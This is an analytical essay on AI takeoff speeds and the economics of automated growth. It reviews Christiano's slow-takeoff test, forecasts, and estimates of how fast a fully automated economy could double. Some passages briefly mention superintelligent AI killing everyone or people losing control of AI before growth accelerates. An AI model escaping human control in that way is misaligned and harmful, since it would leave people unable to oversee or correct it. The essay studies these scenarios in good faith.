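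The search found two apparent cases. Output doubled in the 1,000 years between 4000 BC and 3000 BC, although it had never before doubled in as few as 4,000 years. It also doubled in the 6,000 years between 10,000 BC and 4000 BC, with no record of an earlier doubling within 24,000 years. The second case is less certain because the older records are sparse, but at the pace of growth just before 10,000 BC, a doubling would have taken about 45,000 years.

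A third candidate narrowly fails to qualify. Output doubled in the 300 years after 1300 and had not doubled in the 1,200 years before 1300. But it had doubled in the 1,200 years ending in 1200 and then fell, so part of the growth after 1300 was a recovery.

Both cases coincide with the spread of farming, not the Industrial Revolution. Since 3000 BC, every doubling in these data has followed one that took no more than four times as long. A fast takeoff would therefore be very unusual, though perhaps not unprecedented. The evidence for the two cases is weak, because both depend on the ancient population estimates that Garfinkel criticised. AI Impacts also warned in a May 2020 note that the spreadsheet behind the search was temporarily wrong, but it kept both cases when it updated the article that September.

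### Why Christiano expects a slow takeoff

Christiano argues that a worse version of a technology is easier to build than a better one, and that a slightly worse version of a transformative AI system would have almost as large an effect. If a developer can raise enough money to train a system that could take over the world, someone else could have raised half as much six months earlier, trained a less powerful system that still transformed the world, and made enormous profits in the meantime. For the same reason, he expects mediocre self-improving AI systems to come before great ones. Slow adoption does not change his view, because although companies take a long time to put today's AI to use and might deploy a very powerful system quickly, he expects systems in between to take an intermediate time.

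Christiano concedes that nuclear weapons did not follow this pattern, and he takes the comparison between humans and chimpanzees seriously. The two species' brains are similar, but only humans have built an industrial economy. He answers that evolution never selected chimpanzees for being useful, whereas AI developers try to make every system as useful as they can.

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) later debated the essay. Yudkowsky, who expects superintelligent AI to kill everyone, accepted that there are always technical precursors but denied that they must have economic effects of a similar size. His example was a nuclear reactor, where a chain reaction dies out if each neutron leads to 0.999 new ones and grows if it leads to 1.001, so a tiny change in design can change the output enormously. He also argued that adoption depends on more than technology. Scientists can already design a vaccine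 in a day, he said, and bureaucracy accounts for the rest of the time it takes to release one. Governments could raise output today by opening borders and allowing more houses to be built. If they forbid this, he expects them to forbid AI systems from building houses too.

Yudkowsky forecasts that growth will stay near 5% a year until the world ends abruptly. He agreed to call this a fast takeoff if an AI system that consumes the solar system in a few days counts as a one-year doubling of output. His point about regulation supports a fast result only if later systems can overcome the barriers that held back earlier ones. If the barriers are permanent, output never doubles in a year and the test gives no result.

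### The case that steady progress will look fast

*A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* makes the argument behind the worked example without the numbers. The post divides the economy into a part driven by AI and a part driven by everything else. If the AI part grows steadily but much faster than the rest, it barely affects total output until it is almost as large as the rest, and soon afterwards it dominates. Output could then fail Christiano's test even though technical progress was slow by any normal standard.

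Christiano replied using the model of perfect substitutes, in which the boundary between a slow and a fast takeoff is roughly threefold growth a year. He thought the economic output of general-purpose AI was already growing faster than that, so he would have to predict a fast takeoff from the model alone. But he listed several reasons to expect a slower takeoff than the model implies.

The most important factor is that humans and AI systems are complements to some degree, so together they produce more than the sum of what each would produce alone. In Hanson's constant-elasticity equation, with the constant a set to 0.5, total output is (√H + √A)², where H is what humans would produce alone and A is what machines would. If H is constant, the yearly growth factor of A that separates slow takeoff from fast rises from about 3 under perfect substitution to 5.6. If A multiplied by five every year,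 takeoff would therefore fail the test under perfect substitution but pass it here. Christiano gives perhaps a 30% chance that one source of complementarity, the difficulty AI systems have with long tasks, will be enough by itself to make takeoff clearly slow.

He also expects capital to hold back growth. AI progress depends on building computers and running large experiments as well as on researchers, so doubling the number of AI researchers would not double the results. Researchers working at the same time also duplicate one another's work. Part of recent AI growth has come from rapid increases in investment, and those increases will be harder to sustain once companies are already spending hundreds of billions of dollars.

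Other considerations make a fast takeoff more likely. Only a small share of people work on AI research, perhaps millions even when transformative AI arrives. If half of all AI labour went into AI research, it could speed up progress noticeably once it matched the work of millions of people, long before it matched the work of billions. In the worked example with m at 3, machine output takes more than six years to grow from a thousandth of human output to the same level. If AI systems were speeding up AI research throughout those years, m would probably not stay at 3. Christiano adds that extra AI systems are worth very little today but should eventually be worth at least as much as extra workers, so their economic value may grow faster than their number.

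The result also depends on how one values machine output. In the example, a unit of machine output is worth as much as a unit of human output, but no existing statistic measures AI that way. The estimate in Import AI that quality-adjusted AI output was growing by 2,600% a year corresponds to m = 27. Total output would then grow by only 4% over the four years before its first one-year doubling. AI companies' revenues, which grow far more slowly, would give a much lower m. Christiano expects takeoff to be fast by some plausible measures of output and slow by others, depending mostly on the value given to AI research relative to other mental work.

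He thinks the biggest question is how much revenue general-purpose AI will earn before it becomes transformative. If it earns tens of trillions of dollars a year, a slow takeoff is very likely. If it earns only tens or hundreds of billions, whether the takeoff is slow will depend heavily on how one counts the value of speculative investments in AI.

Christiano gave a fast takeoff a 30% probability in his 2018 essay. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* later reported his estimate as about one third, and Christiano said 40% to 50% in his reply to the post. Nearly all of the increase came from paths close to the boundary between slow and fast takeoff. He puts less than 10% on a jump from an ordinary economy straight to overwhelmingly powerful AI, so his view of the future changed less than one might infer from the overall increase.

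### Why Kokotajlo expects a fast takeoff

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster and the corresponding author on the search for precedents, has put the probability of a fast takeoff by this test at about 85%, mainly because of timing. He thinks superintelligent AI may be only a few years away and would double world output in a year or less. A slow takeoff requires weaker systems to spread through the economy and double it first, and on his timeline they will not have enough time.

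The arithmetic supports him if the timeline is right. Suppose output grows by 3% in both 2027 and 2028, and a one-year doubling begins at the start of 2031. For the takeoff to be slow, output would have to double over the four years from 2027 to 2030, which would require growth of 37% a year in 2029 and 2030. Each further year of ordinary growth makes a slow takeoff less plausible for any given early start to the one-year doubling, but it is also some evidence that the start date is too early.

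Kokotajlo also accepts an argument from Rob Bensinger that a slow takeoff requires too many conditions to hold. AI must become capable enough to double the economy but must not lead to superintelligence within the next four years. Companies must choose to develop and sell such systems widely, and regulators must let them. A one-year doubling must also happen afterwards. The first condition seems a serious obstacle. But the argument overstates the likelihood of a fast takeoff, because some conditions could fail without a fast takeoff following. If regulators block AI permanently, for example, neither doubling happens.

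Kokotajlo objects to using output for this purpose at all, because he thinks people could lose control of AI before growth accelerates.

### What forecasters expect

Metaculus' *Will there be a complete 4 year interval in which world output* (2018) collects public forecasts of the probability that Christiano's prediction will come true. The combined forecast was 57% in April 2025 and again that October, when 222 people had contributed. Metaculus' *Will a 8-year gross world product doubling complete before a 2-year doubling* (2022) puts the companion prediction at 61%, but with only 45 forecasters. The worked example suggests that the companion prediction should be less likely, so its slightly higher forecast probably means little.

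WilliamKiely (2020), in *Will there be a 4 year interval in which world output doubles*, asked whether any four-year doubling would happen before 2050. The forecast was 43% in October 2025, up from 34% on Metaculus in December 2024. A slow takeoff before 2050 would include a four-year doubling by then, so this forecast implies that its probability is at most 43%. The 57% figure is consistent with that only if its forecasters are looking beyond 2050, or are assuming that a one-year doubling will eventually happen and predicting only whether a four-year doubling comes first. It is better read as slightly favouring a slow takeoff if growth does explode than as a prediction that growth will explode.

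## Estimating how fast an automated economy could double

Forecasters can also estimate a doubling time from the value of today's factory equipment and its yearly output, which governments publish for each industry. These figures indicate how long the equipment would take to replace itself if it could run without human workers.

### Two quick payback estimates

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar made two such estimates in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they call a rough research note. Both are payback times, or how long a machine or an industry takes to produce enough to replace itself. Davidson and Hadshar assume today's physical technology and plenty of cheap AI to control it.

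To find an industry's payback time, they divide the value of its equipment and buildings by its yearly value added, which is its sales minus the goods and services it buys from other firms and uses up. A factory worth $1 billion that adds $1 billion a year pays for itself in one year, and one that adds $500 million takes two. (The note prints the formulas for both estimates upside down, but its worked examples use them correctly.)

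The note also gives its figures for US manufacturing in billions of dollars when they should be in trillions. *Gross domestic product (GDP) by industry* (2025), a US Bureau of Economic Analysis table, puts the sector's value added at $2.68 trillion in 2022. If the sector's capital was worth $5.4 trillion, which is apparently the intended figure, the payback time was two years. That capital figure is plausible because it is about a fifth of the $27 trillion that Binder gives for all private US equipment and structures.

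Capital with a payback time of two years can double in less than two years. If every new machine starts work as soon as it is finished, capital grows at a continuous rate of 0.5 a year and doubles in 1.4 years. If 10% of it also wears out each year, it doubles in 1.7 years.

Davidson and Hadshar adjust the two-year figure in both directions. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, and the calculation ignores the cost of labour, which makes up very roughly half the cost of producing capital. They expect robots to cost less than workers, and they think running factories day and night would more than make up for the remaining slowdown. They also think very capable AI management could shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four, which brings their estimate down from about two years to a year or less. This last adjustment has the largest effect and the weakest support.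 It is based on how far the best workers and firms outperform average ones today, and some of that advantage comes from better equipment.

The other estimate divides the cost of a humanoid robot by the yearly value of its work. An American manual labourer earns about $40,000 a year. Davidson and Hadshar assume a robot would do six times as much work, because it would work three times as many hours and be twice as productive as an average worker. Its work would be worth $240,000 a year, so a robot that cost $100,000 would pay for itself in five months.

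They consider five months too short. The price of a robot includes only a small charge for the factory that made it. If the manufacturer spreads the cost of its factory over ten years, an economy that doubles its factories every year must pay that cost ten times as fast. Factories also take one or two years to build, and a five-month doubling would require building them in weeks, at far greater expense. A two-year doubling avoids most of these extra costs. The factory charge rises only fivefold, and a robot does almost five times as much work in two years as in five months. They therefore raise the estimate to one to two years. They then reduce it to about one year, because human mental work might account for half the cost of making a robot, and AI would do that work cheaply.

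Both estimates assume that the economy reinvests everything it produces. *The Industrial Explosion* acknowledges, in a reply to a comment, that doublings would take five times as long if investment stayed at about 20% of output, as it is now.

A single robot can pay for itself much faster than the economy can double. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot replacing $30-an-hour labour around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks, but he still finds that the economy would take about a year to double. Robots are only a small part of what has to double. The economy also needs more steel mills, power plants and machine factories, which take much longer to pay for themselves.

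### The maximum growth rate in a simple economy

A better estimate therefore has to cover the whole supply chain. The maximum growth rate is the fastest steady rate at which an economy can expand if it reinvests all its output. Economists call it the von Neumann growth rate, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out how to compute it.

In an invented economy with two industries, one makes machines and the other produces energy. Making a machine uses 0.3 units of energy, and producing a unit of energy uses 0.1 units. Making one machine a year requires having one machine in place, and producing one unit of energy a year requires two machines.

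Suppose the economy has 50 machines and uses 30 to make more machines. Those 30 produce 30 new machines and use 9 units of energy a year. The other 20 produce 10 units of energy a year and use 1, leaving the 9 that the first 30 use. The stock of 50 machines grows by 30 a year, a continuous rate of 0.6.

No other division of the machines produces faster growth. If 25 work in each industry, some of the energy goes unused and the economy makes only 25 new machines a year. If 35 make machines, there is too little energy and the economy makes only 22.5 new machines a year. An economy that starts with the wrong mix of industries needs time to correct it, and the United States would need several years.

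Wear and consumption both reduce the growth rate:

| Assumptions | Net new machines a year, per 50 | Growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No wear, no consumption | 30 | 0.6 | 1.2 years |
| 10% of machines wear out each year | 25 | 0.5 | 1.4 years |
| 10% wear out, and half of new machines go to consumption | 10 | 0.2 | 3.5 years |

Consuming half of all new machines cuts growth by more than half, because the economy must still replace the ones that wear out.

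The example also shows why one industry's payback time can be a misleading guide to the whole economy's growth: it depends on prices. If a unit of energy costs as much as a machine, and we ignore wear, the machine industry adds value worth 0.7 machines a year for each machine it uses, while the energy industry adds 0.45. The economy's actual growth rate is 0.6. Both ratios equal 0.6 only if a unit of energy costs as much as one and a third machines. Davidson and Hadshar's factory estimate depends on prices in the same way.

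With many industries, the calculation becomes a matrix equation:

x = Ux + Wx + gKx

Here x lists the output of every industry. For each unit of an industry's output, U gives the goods it uses up, W the goods that replace its worn-out capital, and K the capital it needs. The equation means that all output goes into current production, replacement or expansion. When all the industries depend on one another, they can all have positive output at only one growth rate g, which is the maximum.

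### Binder's estimate for the United States

In the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder solves this equation for the United States with 398 industries. Binder takes the figures for the goods each industry uses up from the government's input-output table for 2017, which records what every industry buys from every other. Companion statistics give the capital in each industry, divided into about 60 types, and how quickly it wears out. Equipment typically loses 10–20% of its value a year, and structures 2–4%. Binder adds about $7 trillion of roads, water systems and publicly owned power plants that private industry relies on.

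The government reports capital data for only about 70 broad industry groups, so every industry within a group gets the same ratio of capital to output. An industry that needs unusually expensive equipment can therefore look cheaper to copy than it is.

Binder notes that the economist Wassily Leontief, who developed input-output tables, used them in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and was right to within a couple of percentage points. This is some evidence that industries' needs stay stable for a few years, but it comes from an ordinary economy whose output was nowhere near doubling every year.

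The growth rate also depends on how intensively factories use their equipment. Binder considers four levels:

- current use, as factories report it
- full production within existing shifts
- emergency use, with round-the-clock shifts and realistic pauses for maintenance
- operation during all 168 hours of the week, with no pauses at all

He expects an automated economy to operate between the last two. The table gives his continuous yearly growth rates. Each row includes the costs in the rows above it, and the last column converts the emergency rate into a doubling time.

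| What the estimate includes | Current use | Full production | Emergency use | All 168 hours | Doubling time at emergency use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 1.38 | 0.8 years |
| Cost of robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 1.26 | 0.9 years |
| Twice as much capital in mining | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 1.20 | 1.0 years |
| Construction and delivery lags | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 1.2 years |
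| Consumption | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 2.2 years |

The hours that factories run affect the estimated growth rate more than robots, computing, mining and lags combined. Running factories all week instead of at current use more than doubles the rate, while including those four factors lowers it by 26–31%. At current use, an economy that consumes some of its output would take three years to double, compared with 1.2 years if its factories never stopped.

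Binder's calculation assumes that a machine wears out at the same yearly rate however many hours it runs. If wear rose in proportion to output, the growth rate would be 0.025 lower at emergency use and 0.09 lower at 168 hours a week. He points out that buildings and pipelines deteriorate mostly with age, and that part of measured depreciation reflects machines becoming obsolete, which would not happen if technology were fixed.

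In an economy growing this fast, construction, machinery and basic metals would make up much more of output than they do today. With robots and computing included, construction would rise from 4.7% to 19.5% of output, machinery from 1.1% to 17.1%, and basic metals from 0.6% to 6.7%. Binder warns against taking the exact shares literally, because they use current prices and relative prices would change substantially.

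### The cost of robots and computing

Full automation replaces wages with the cost of machines, which the economy must also build. Binder assumes that a robot body costs $30,000 and replaces about four full-time workers. He charges each industry for robots in proportion to its physical labour, and for computing in proportion to all its labour, because AI systems in data centres would both control the robots and do the office work.

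For computing, he uses the same brain estimate as Erdil and Besiroglu, 10¹⁵ operations a second. A server with eight AI chips performs about 30 times as many. Including its share of the data centre, it costs about $425,000. Because people work only about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, one server running continuously could replace about 130 of them. At $70,000 a worker, their work is worth $9.1 million a year, so the server would pay for itself in about two and a half weeks. (Binder gives the figure as about a week.)

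At these prices, replacing labour reduces the emergency growth rate only from 0.85 to 0.79. If the robots cost ten times as much and replacing a worker took ten times as much computing, the rate would fall to 0.46, with a doubling time of 1.5 years, or 2.1 years at current plant use. In Binder's own table, this tenfold increase lengthens the emergency doubling time by about 70%, which seems to conflict with the claim in his August essay that it would not significantly affect growth. Growth would still be very fast by present standards.

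A tenfold increase does not cover all the uncertainty, because the plausible range for the computing power needed to match a brain spans four orders of magnitude. At 100 times the central estimate, replacing one worker would require about $330,000 of data-centre capital, which would take almost five years to pay for itself. In a reply to readers, Binder agreed that a thousandfold increase in computing costs could seriously slow growth, but he doubted that it would last long, because the cost of running AI systems keeps falling.

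### Worse mines and a different energy supply

Rapid growth would force mining companies to use poorer deposits. When ore contains half as much metal, they have to process about twice as much rock per tonne of metal, which takes roughly twice as much equipment. Binder estimates how much more capital mining would need if the whole economy grew to several times its present size.

Copper is the most important constraint among the metals that industry uses in bulk. Typical copper ore contained about 2% copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5% today. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's capital would take roughly as much copper as people have mined in all of history. The last ore mined for that doubling would contain about 0.37% copper and require 1.4 times as much mining capital per tonne as today. For an economy ten times as large, the last ore would contain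 about 0.15% copper and require 3.3 times as much. Below about 0.1%, copper no longer forms separate mineral grains, and extracting it could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Aluminium could replace copper in most electrical uses, though the parts would be somewhat larger.

Iron is much less of a problem, because the poorest ores in use still contain about half as much iron as the richest. Binder finds that realistic increases in the cost of mining metals would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02, because a fast-growing economy would use more steel than any other metal. A few specialised metals, such as dysprosium for magnets and iridium for making hydrogen, could need seven times as much mining capital in an economy ten times as large, though both have substitutes.

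Oil is a bigger constraint. People have extracted about 1.57 trillion barrels, and about 1.5 trillion recoverable barrels remain. Binder estimates that building a second capital stock as large as today's would use 0.7 to 1 trillion barrels, including fuel burned during construction. An economy five times as large would need 2.5 to 3.5 trillion barrels, more than remains. If oil and gas production took five times as much capital, the emergency growth rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.58. Natural gas would last until the economy was eight to ten times its present size. Coal would last much longer, but burning it on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate.

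An economy could avoid these limits by running everything on electricity from other sources. Binder rebuilds the energy part of his model for this case. He assumes that one unit of electricity can replace three units of fossil energy, because electric motors waste much less than engines do. With emergency plant use and projected 2030 costs, the results are:

| Energy supply | Growth rate | Doubling time |
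|---|---|---|
| Today's fossil-based supply | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| Solar without storage | 0.68 | 1.0 years |
| Wind | 0.65 | 1.1 years |
| Nuclear | 0.50 | 1.4 years |
| Solar with four hours of batteries | 0.45 | 1.5 years |

At 2023 costs, solar with batteries gives a growth rate of 0.37 and a doubling time of 1.9 years. These figures leave out construction lags, consumption, extra transmission lines and backup, so the complete doubling time would be longer. A reader objected that four hours of battery storage would not make solar power reliable, and Binder agreed. Solar without storage is therefore not a realistic way to power the whole economy, and even the 1.9-year figure is optimistic.

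The main estimate looks somewhat high. Binder doubles the capital needed in mining to represent both poorer ores and a switch to a more expensive energy supply, which gives a growth rate of 0.70, higher than for any of the electrified economies in the table. If nuclear power or solar with batteries had to supply all the energy, the growth rate would be 0.45–0.50 even before accounting for lags.

A comment on *The Industrial Explosion* argues that the doubling time can't be shorter than the energy payback time of solar panels, which is how long a panel takes to generate the energy needed to make another. Published estimates of payback range from one to four years, depending on the type of panel. But because new panels can immediately supply energy for making others, a one-year payback allows a doubling time of 0.7 years, and a four-year payback allows 2.8 years. To grow at Binder's rate of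 0.45, a solar economy would need panels with a payback well below 2.2 years, since it would also need energy for everything else. Another reader replied that payback times could become much shorter, since some plants double within days, but that would require better technology.

### Waiting for factories to open

A factory produces nothing while it is under construction, and the delay costs more in an economy that is growing quickly. In the two-sector economy without wear, suppose new machines wait half a year before they start work. The machines entering service today were made half a year ago, when the economy was smaller. The growth rate then has to satisfy

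g = 0.6 × e^(−g/2)

The solution is 0.47, so the doubling time rises from 1.2 to 1.5 years. With a two-year wait, the growth rate is 0.32 and the doubling time is 2.2 years. In both cases the doubling time rises by less than the wait, because existing machines keep producing in the meantime.

Binder makes the same correction with separate lags for structures and equipment. The average lag for a building is about half its construction time, because builders install some materials at the start and others just before the end. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. Binder thinks robots working around the clock could finish them in three to six months.

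His main estimate is more cautious. It uses an average lag of six months for structures, equivalent to a one-year construction time, and one month for equipment. These lags reduce the emergency growth rate from 0.70 to 0.59. A separate test leaves out the extra mining costs and uses lags of two years for structures and six months for equipment. Growth is then 0.46, so the economy would still double every 18 months even with long delays.

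Using only two lags could hide especially slow construction in one industry. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives each industry its own lag and finds a growth rate of 0.68, compared with 0.63 for the two-lag method. The two-lag method therefore doesn't seem to overstate growth.

### How much output people consume

The last row of Binder's table assumes that people consume some of the economy's output. He uses a standard model in which a planner weighs consumption now against more consumption later. The growth rate the planner chooses is

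g = (g* − ρ) / η

where g* is the maximum growth rate and ρ is the yearly rate at which the planner discounts the future. The constant η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. A higher η makes the planner consume more now, because everyone will be richer later anyway.

Binder's results are consistent with η of 1.5 and ρ of 0.1, which reduce a maximum rate of 0.59 to about 0.32. Estimates of η mostly range from 1 to 2, and a survey of more than 200 economists found an average of 1.35. A discount rate (ρ) of 0.1 is high, but Binder argues that a large value could make sense if rapid automation created a serious risk of disaster. With η at 1.35 and ρ at 0.01, the growth rate would be 0.43 and the economy would double in 1.6 years.

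No single planner would make this choice in practice, and countries would also reinvest to keep up with rivals. In Binder's example, two equally large countries have a maximum growth rate of 0.8. If one reinvests everything and the other reinvests half, the first has more than twice the output of the second after two years. Whether such rivalry would keep consumption low for years is a political question that can't be answered with input-output data.

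### Other countries

Binder repeats the free-labour calculation for 18 wealthy countries, using 2018 data from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. Germany is the slowest, with a growth rate of 0.39 and a doubling time of 1.8 years. The growth rate is 0.50 in Japan, 0.54 in the United States and 0.68 in France. The average, which excludes Ireland and the United Kingdom, is 0.54, giving a doubling time of 1.3 years. The rates for those two countries, 1.14 and 0.92, reflect problems with the data. For example, multinational companies report profits in Ireland that they earned with factories elsewhere.

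These data divide each economy into only 45 industries. For the United States, they give a lower growth rate than the 0.61 from the more detailed tables, so Binder suspects that the figures for other countries are also slightly too low. He couldn't find reliable data for China, but he expects growth there to be somewhat faster because its industries use more labour relative to capital.

The figures for different countries are similar, so the American result probably does not come from something peculiar to the American economy. But every country's figure relies on the same assumptions, so the similarity does not test them. The agreement with Davidson and Hadshar also adds little independent support, because they credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting the factory estimate, and they reach one year by assuming large gains from AI management that Binder leaves out.

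### What the estimate leaves out

Binder treats the economy as closed, so it can't import whatever is scarce. The calculation assumes that each industry always uses inputs in the same proportions and that twice as many factories produce twice as much. It also assumes that the economy already has the best mix of industries and that machines can do all the work in them, though humans may still do some tasks.

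The estimate is too slow for several reasons. It includes no improvement in technology beyond what full automation requires, and it doesn't allow for firms replacing copper with aluminium when copper becomes expensive. As the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* points out, the input-output tables also still include spending that exists only because factories employ people, such as lunches for miners and offices for managers.

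Binder argues that economists who predict slow growth are implicitly predicting that full automation will not happen, which he calls a claim about technology rather than economics. This goes a little too far, because growth also depends on how much people choose to reinvest and whether governments allow the expansion. Someone who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), Moorhouse's podcast interview with Binder, commented that Binder's work shows that an industrial explosion is possible but shows very little about how likely it is. That seems right, because a maximum growth rate can only show what is possible.

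The most detailed objection from readers concerned computer chips. One commenter suspected that doubling the production of advanced chips every year would be difficult with current technology, and that this might limit the growth of all other capital. Binder replied that chips are only a small share of the capital such an economy needs, even if they are expensive, and that building more chip factories in advance could compensate for long lead times. The commenter answered that chip production is extremely complex and that more money might not be enough to expand it so quickly. Even if chips did not limit the first doubling, they might become the bottleneck after, say, four.

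Binder's reply works if chip production can expand after a long lead time. With a growth rate of 0.59, a two-year lead time means starting about 3.3 times as much new chip capacity as the economy needs now, which is feasible for an industry that uses a small share of all capital. But the reply fails if a few specialised machines or skills limit chip production at any price. An input-output table cannot show such a limit, because it records what an industry buys, not how fast its suppliers can expand. Another comment suggested that the most advanced chips might be hard to scale up, while older designs would be much easier. Binder remained sceptical of the objection but said he had not investigated it in detail and that a bottleneck could be hidden inside one of his broader industries.

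Another reader asked who would buy everything if the economy doubled every month. People would have to want a new car every other day, so the reader expected their wants to limit growth as long as humans remained in control. Someone replied by comparing automated factories to those of settlers on an alien planet, who can keep building more whether or not the local animals want the products, and added that countries might also build without limit in an arms race. The reader who had raised the objection didn't think these special cases described an economy's normal future.

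Binder answers the question about demand by pointing out that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, even before counting new products and personal services. That is more than three doublings, so existing wants could support several years of growth at about one doubling a year. After that, the argument depends on new wants or on competition between countries, and neither is easy to predict from today's spending.

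## Timing the first doublings from today's economy

The first doubling after automation would take longer than later ones, because today's economy makes few of the machines that make machines. An economy growing at its maximum rate would devote about a sixth of its output to machinery, compared with about 1% in the United States. Manufacturers would first have to make more machine tools, then use them to equip new factories, steel mills and power plants. Machines would probably not take over every job at once, so people might still do much of the work during some of the early growth.

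### Growth while people still do some of the work

A simple formula relates long-run growth to the share of production that machines carry out. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* takes it from a model by the economist Joseph Zeira:

growth of output per worker = g / (1 − α)

Here g is the yearly improvement in technology and α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, which rises as machines take over more tasks. Dividing by 1 − α accounts for a feedback in which better technology raises output, people invest part of the extra output in machines, and the machines raise output again. If capital earns a third of income and technology improves by 1.33% a year, output per worker grows by 2% a year.

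Trammell and Korinek apply the same formula to full automation with a fixed supply of land. If landowners receive 5% of income and machines earn the rest, α is 0.95 and long-run growth rises more than tenfold. In the example, annual growth rises from 2% to 27%, and the economy doubles every 2.6 years.

The formula gives an economy's long-run growth rate but not the time needed to reach it, which can be very long. Suppose an economy saves 24% of its output, has a capital-output ratio of 3 and loses 5% of its capital to wear each year. If automation raised α to 0.95 overnight and changed nothing else, output would at first grow by only 4% a year. Growth would take about 55 years to reach 10% and about 150 years to reach 20%. It would rise this slowly because capital starts out growing by just 3% a year, and technology has to make each machine about four times as productive before growth gets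 close to its long-run rate of 27%. A fast transition therefore needs much higher savings, or capital that copies itself much faster than today's.

The historical record doesn't clearly support the formula. Machines have been taking over tasks since the Industrial Revolution, but for most of that time growth and capital's share of income stayed roughly constant. Even so, automation seems to have contributed a great deal to growth. The economists Jones and Tonetti calculated that productivity growth in private businesses between 1950 and 2023 would have been 87% lower if machines had kept improving but had taken over no new tasks after 1950. Machines improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people did, so most of the productivity growth came from giving machines more tasks.

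*GATE* (2025), a model from the research institute Epoch AI, separates these two effects. Investment in AI adds "digital workers" to tasks that machines already do and increases the share of tasks that machines can do. Both raise output, which pays for more investment in AI. The model has a fixed list of tasks, so automation can't create new kinds of work, and this could make growth look either faster or slower than it would be. The model also leaves out technical progress unrelated to AI, which makes growth look slower.

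Full automation could also arrive without any improvement in robots. Trammell and Korinek show that if machines can do all human work at some fixed cost, rising wages eventually make them worth buying. In their example, equipment accounts for a third of income, and firms start buying these machines once equipment per worker is worth half as much as a machine that replaces a worker.

### Hanson's model of machine labour

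Robin Hanson wrote one of the earliest formal models of an economy with machine workers. Economists usually date *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* to 2001, but Hanson announced a first draft in September 1998 as *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (1998). Output in the model is

Y = A · L^α · K^β · M^γ

where A is technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers and K is all other capital. Each exponent shows how strongly output responds to an input, so 1% more labour raises output by α%. Hanson sets α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02. These add up to less than 1, which means that doubling every input less than doubles output.

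Long-run growth is then

g = (a + αn + γp) / (1 − β − γ)

with technology improving at a rate a of 1% a year, population growing at a rate n of 1.5%, and computer prices halving every two years, which makes their continuous rate of decline, p, about 35% a year. The result is growth of 4.3% a year, or a doubling every 16 years.

When computers become cheap enough to replace workers, firms can expand the workforce by buying more computers. In the formula, α falls to zero and γ rises from 0.02 to 0.27. Growth rises to 45% a year, and output doubles every 18 months. If some jobs are still done only by people, so that α falls only to 0.05, output doubles every 27 months.

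All of this acceleration depends on computers continuing to get cheaper. If their price stopped falling, growth with machine workers would be 4.3%, the same as before they arrived. Binder's estimate doesn't depend on technical progress because he assumes that twice as many factories produce twice as much. Hanson assumes diminishing returns to keep his estimate conservative.

A more dramatic result appears in a variation on the model. When α falls from 0.25 to 0.241, the doubling time drops from 16 years to 13 months. The parameter is the exponent on human labour, which is roughly the share of output that human workers receive. In this variation, technology and computer prices improve with experience instead of at fixed rates, and the growth formula becomes

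g = αn / (1 − β − φ − γ/(1 − ψ))

The constants φ and ψ measure how quickly experience improves general technology and lowers computer prices, respectively. Hanson sets φ to 0.23 and ψ to 0.89 to reproduce the 16-year doubling time.

| Human labour's exponent (α) | Computers' exponent (γ) | Bottom line of the formula | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.02 | about 0.09 | 16 years |
| 0.241 | 0.029 | about 0.006 | 13 months |
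| 0.24 | 0.03 | below zero | no steady growth; growth keeps accelerating |

This fall in α is small for human labour but raises the computers' exponent by nearly half. Dividing by 1 − ψ then multiplies the effect by nine, which brings the formula's denominator close to zero, where tiny changes in the inputs greatly change the doubling time. For example, using the rounded constants printed in the paper gives 15 months instead of 13. In the basic model, the same fall in α shortens the doubling time only from 16 years to 14. The 13-month figure therefore shows that an economy could be close to runaway growth if experience lowers computer prices this strongly, but it is not evidence that automating another 1% of work would transform the real economy.

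Hanson also considers computers that take over jobs gradually, starting with those where people have the smallest advantage. Suppose people's advantage is three times as large in the job at the 75th percentile as in the one at the 25th. If the price of computers halved every two years and output per person grew by 22% a year, computers could go from doing a quarter of jobs to three-quarters in four years. But that growth rate is an assumption, and it already implies that output per person more than doubles during those four years.

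Neither version includes delays in building machines, and both compare long-run growth rates. Hanson argued that such fast growth was plausible by citing his work on growth modes, which gave a median prediction that the world economy would start doubling every one to two years around 2025. World output grew by about 3% in 2025.

### People working under AI direction

AI could raise physical output before robots can replace manual workers. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar describe a stage in which AI systems direct people. Workers might wear phones with cameras and microphones so that an AI could watch each task and give advice as they worked. The AI could also redesign procedures across the factory and coordinate large projects. Since this requires AI to improve only at mental work, Davidson and Hadshar expect it to come before fully automated factories.

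They estimate that output could rise about tenfold:

| Source of the gain | Increase in physical output |
|---|---|
| Average workers perform like the best ones | about 2-fold |
| Average firms operate like the best ones | about 3-fold |
| Office workers move to manual jobs | about 2-fold |
| Total | about 10-fold |

The first two figures depend on the gap between the best and the average workers and firms, which also shortens the factory estimate. The third is a guess about how many people would change jobs once AI did their office work.

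A tenfold increase would mean 3.3 doublings before robots begin to copy themselves, which seems too high for the economy as a whole. Doubling the number of manual workers doesn't double output unless they also get more machines. If labour earns two-thirds of income, the textbook production function implies that doubling labour alone raises output by about 59%. Better instructions also can't get much more electricity out of a power plant that already runs near capacity. Some industries could grow severalfold with their present equipment, but tenfold growth in all of them would require much of the construction that a robot economy would need.

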